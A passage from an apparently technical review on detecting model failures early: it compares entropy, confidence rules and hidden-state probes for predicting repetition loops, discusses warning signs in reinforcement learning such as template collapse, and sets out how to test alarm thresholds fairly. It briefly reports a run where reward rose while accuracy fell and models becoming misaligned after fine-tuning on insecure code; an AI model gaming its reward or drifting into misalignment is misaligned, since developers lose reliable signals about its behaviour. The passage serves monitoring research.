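| Apertus 8B | Confidence rules | 100% | 11–13% | 11–13% |
| Apertus 8B | Hidden-state probe | 100% | 66% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random alarms | 29% | 34% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Confidence rules | 84–94% | 10–12% | 9–10% |
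| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden-state probe | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | Random alarms | 35% | 17% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | Confidence rules | 97–98% | 5–8% | 5–7% |
| Mistral 7B | Hidden-state probe | 99% | 26% | 26% |

As a share of all loops, the confidence rules warned about as often as random alarms. De Negri and colleagues conclude that the rules warn less often, because a smaller share of the rules' alarms come before the loop, but their comparison leaves out the roughly two thirds of loops for which random alarms never go off.

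Entropy was very good at detecting loops that had already started. On Apertus, it separated looping answers from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.997, but its median first alarm came 536 tokens after the loop began. AUROC over finished answers doesn't measure how early an alarm comes. A rule that only checks whether an answer has reached the token limit had an AUROC of 0.999, even though it can't give any advance warning.

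The probes' median alarm came 172 tokens before the loop began on Apertus and 137 tokens before on Llama, but 108 tokens after it began on Mistral. The probes were less reliable on prompts from new sources, where only 20% of the Llama probe's alarms and 12% of the Mistral probe's came before the loop.

Low entropy is probably such a poor predictor here because the loop causes it. Before the first repetition, nothing in the text makes the next token unusually predictable. Entropy might better predict a failure that starts with growing uncertainty, but this test doesn't cover one.

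### Warning signs in reinforcement learning

A fall in entropy is a poor warning sign in reinforcement learning because entropy also falls in successful runs. In the runs by Cui and colleagues, entropy fell fastest while accuracy was rising fastest, so stopping training after a 70% fall in entropy would typically have missed the last quarter of the accuracy gain.

A failure can also go unnoticed when entropy stays steady. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are models that take a series of actions to complete a task. They found that the agents' reasoning could stay varied but stop depending on the problem, a failure they call template collapse. For example, an agent might have many ways to say that it will consider its options carefully, and use them whatever the situation.

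Token entropy measures only how much the reasoning varies for a given prompt, so it can stay high while the mutual information between prompt and reasoning falls towards zero.

Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate the mutual information between prompts and reasoning from text that training already produces. They compute the log-probability of each piece of reasoning given each prompt in the batch, and check whether the prompt that produced it gives the highest value. With 64 prompts, guessing would be right 1.6% of the time, so accuracy near that level means the reasoning no longer depends on the prompt.

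One version of the mutual information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, while the correlation for entropy was between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information is therefore a more promising warning sign than entropy, but a correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the differences between runs unexplained. It also doesn't show how often an alarm based on the measure would be wrong, or whether the alarm would come before performance fell.

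Their explanation is that reward has little influence on the update when all answers to a prompt earn similar rewards. Other parts of the training objective, such as an entropy bonus and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, still act on every prompt in the same way. An entropy bonus can then keep the reasoning varied even if it is no longer relevant to the prompt. Consistent with this, the reward term's contribution to the gradient grew with the variance of rewards within a prompt, while the contribution of the other terms stayed about the same. Training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards improved both mutual information and task performance.

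Reward isn't a reliable warning sign either. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward and test results diverge, Verma recommends checking each component of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers should set the alarm threshold before they look at the test runs. With enough signals and thresholds to try, they can nearly always find a combination that would have given a warning before past failures. They should also define failure in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that measured misalignment depends on the judge and the scoring threshold, and that two models with the same misalignment rate may be misaligned in different ways.

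The threshold should also be tested on whole runs that were not used to set it. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are very similar, so 468 checkpoints from 36 runs provide much less evidence than 468 separate runs would. Splitting checkpoints at random would put near-copies of test checkpoints in the data used to set the threshold. The results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model show that a threshold also needs testing on new models.

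False alarms should be counted per run as well as per checkpoint. If each of 13 checkpoints has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 23% of safe runs will have at least one. An alarm is also less useful when the failure is rare. Nearly half of the checkpoints in the test by Nghiem and colleagues were dangerous. If only 1% had been, about two thirds of alarms would have been false at the same error rates.

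The natural alternative to measuring margins is to sample more answers, which measures the behaviour directly. About 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, and about 3,000 give the same chance for one that occurs 0.1% of the time. Measuring a margin on fixed answers takes less computation per answer because the model doesn't have to write anything and no judge has to score the answer. A fair comparison would give both methods the same computing budget, including the computation used to calibrate the margin, and record which method correctly detects a change first.

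Frequent testing may also make advance warning unnecessary. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout fine-tuning on insecure code and tested each for the new skill and for misalignment. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the skill before misalignment appeared. A developer who can go back to an earlier checkpoint needs only a reliable test soon after the change. Early warning is most valuable for behaviour too rare to find by sampling, but such behaviour also provides the fewest examples for setting a threshold.
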